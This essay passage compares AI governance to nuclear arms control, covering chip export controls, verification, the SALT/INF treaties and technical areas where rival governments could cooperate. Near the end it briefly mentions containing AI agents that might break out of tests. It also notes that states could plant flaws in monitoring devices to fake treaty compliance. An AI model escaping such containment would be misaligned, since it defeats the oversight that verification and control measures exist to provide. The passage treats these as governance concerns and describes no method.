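*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The analogy is strongest for hardware. Making a bomb takes uranium or plutonium, and training the largest models takes many advanced chips, so inspectors can track a scarce physical input. Chips are easier to control in that their production relies on fewer manufacturers. Belfield found that each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list had between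 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips had only one to three.

Chips are harder to find than nuclear material once they leave the factory, because they are not radioactive. It is also harder to be sure that a model is gone. The superpowers could not recover the missiles they destroyed under the INF Treaty, but a company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a disk. If someone publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, including people in countries that never signed the agreement.

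Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, whereas the SALT and INF treaties limited weapons that governments owned. An American president who promised to stop a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic would need the legal power to do so, and inspectors would need access to the companies' buildings. The companies also have customers and trade secrets to protect, so they might resist inspections that their government would accept.

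The speed of change is another difference. The SALT II negotiations took almost seven years. If better methods every year halved the computation needed to build a given model, after seven years developers would need less than a hundredth of the original amount. A limit that negotiators set at the start would no longer cover the models they were worried about. They would need a way to change the limit without a new treaty each time, and a suspicious government might see every change as an attempt to gain an advantage.

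Equal terms would also be hard to define. SALT II could set equal limits on launchers and bombers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could know exactly how many chips each had and still disagree about who was ahead.

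Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, partly because past failures show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and some scholars Hatz reviews think it did so because the plan would have preserved the American lead. A Chinese official might likewise think the guardrails Bessent described would preserve an American lead in AI.

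One of the works in the review also argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. This seems to conflict with Gan's result that near equals find it harder to keep an agreement. The difference may be how much a small advantage matters. By the late 1960s a few extra warheads would not have let either superpower win a nuclear war, but a lead of a few months in AI might be decisive, or governments might believe it was. If governments came to think such a lead mattered little, equality could make an AI agreement easier too.

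### What rivals could study together

Governments can work on the instruments for verifying a treaty before the treaty is in place. American and Soviet scientists held the Joint Verification Experiment two years before their governments ratified the nuclear test limit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider what kinds of AI research might allow similar cooperation. They ask whether joint work would make AI more powerful in general, help one rival more than the other, reveal national secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage.

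They judge that research on verification is less risky than jointly testing models or sharing computing infrastructure. A method for confirming how much computation a training run used probably doesn't make the model more capable. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are more dangerous to share, because the questions and correct answers may be secret. Shared computers could help with safety research, but a participant could also use them for something else.

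A country that helped design a monitoring device could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people to find faults. Publication might also have helped in the H20 dispute, since outside experts could have looked for a backdoor instead of weighing a regulator's suspicion against a company's denial. It also shows cheats what they have to defeat, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could guide evaders. But a method that works only while its design is secret would be of little use between rivals, because each would insist on knowing what it was installing.

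Shared definitions and procedures are another relatively safe subject, because officials can write them down without exchanging code. One example from Bucknall and colleagues is a common definition of an AI incident. The planned channel between the United States and China still lacks one, and the two countries could agree on it without revealing how their best models work.

In the early 1960s the United States helped its Cold War rival with safety by sharing the basic idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States benefited from Soviet weapons being harder to set off by accident or without orders, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked. Methods of preventing an AI agent from breaking out of a test might be suitable for sharing for the same reasons, as long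 as the two sides could discuss them without describing the systems they were protecting.

A joint trial of verification could start with older chips and models that neither country considered secret. One team would try to hide a training run in a small data centre, and the other would try to find it using the sensors and records that a treaty might allow. The teams could then swap roles. Both governments would learn how often the methods missed a violation or raised a false alarm before they had to argue about a real case.
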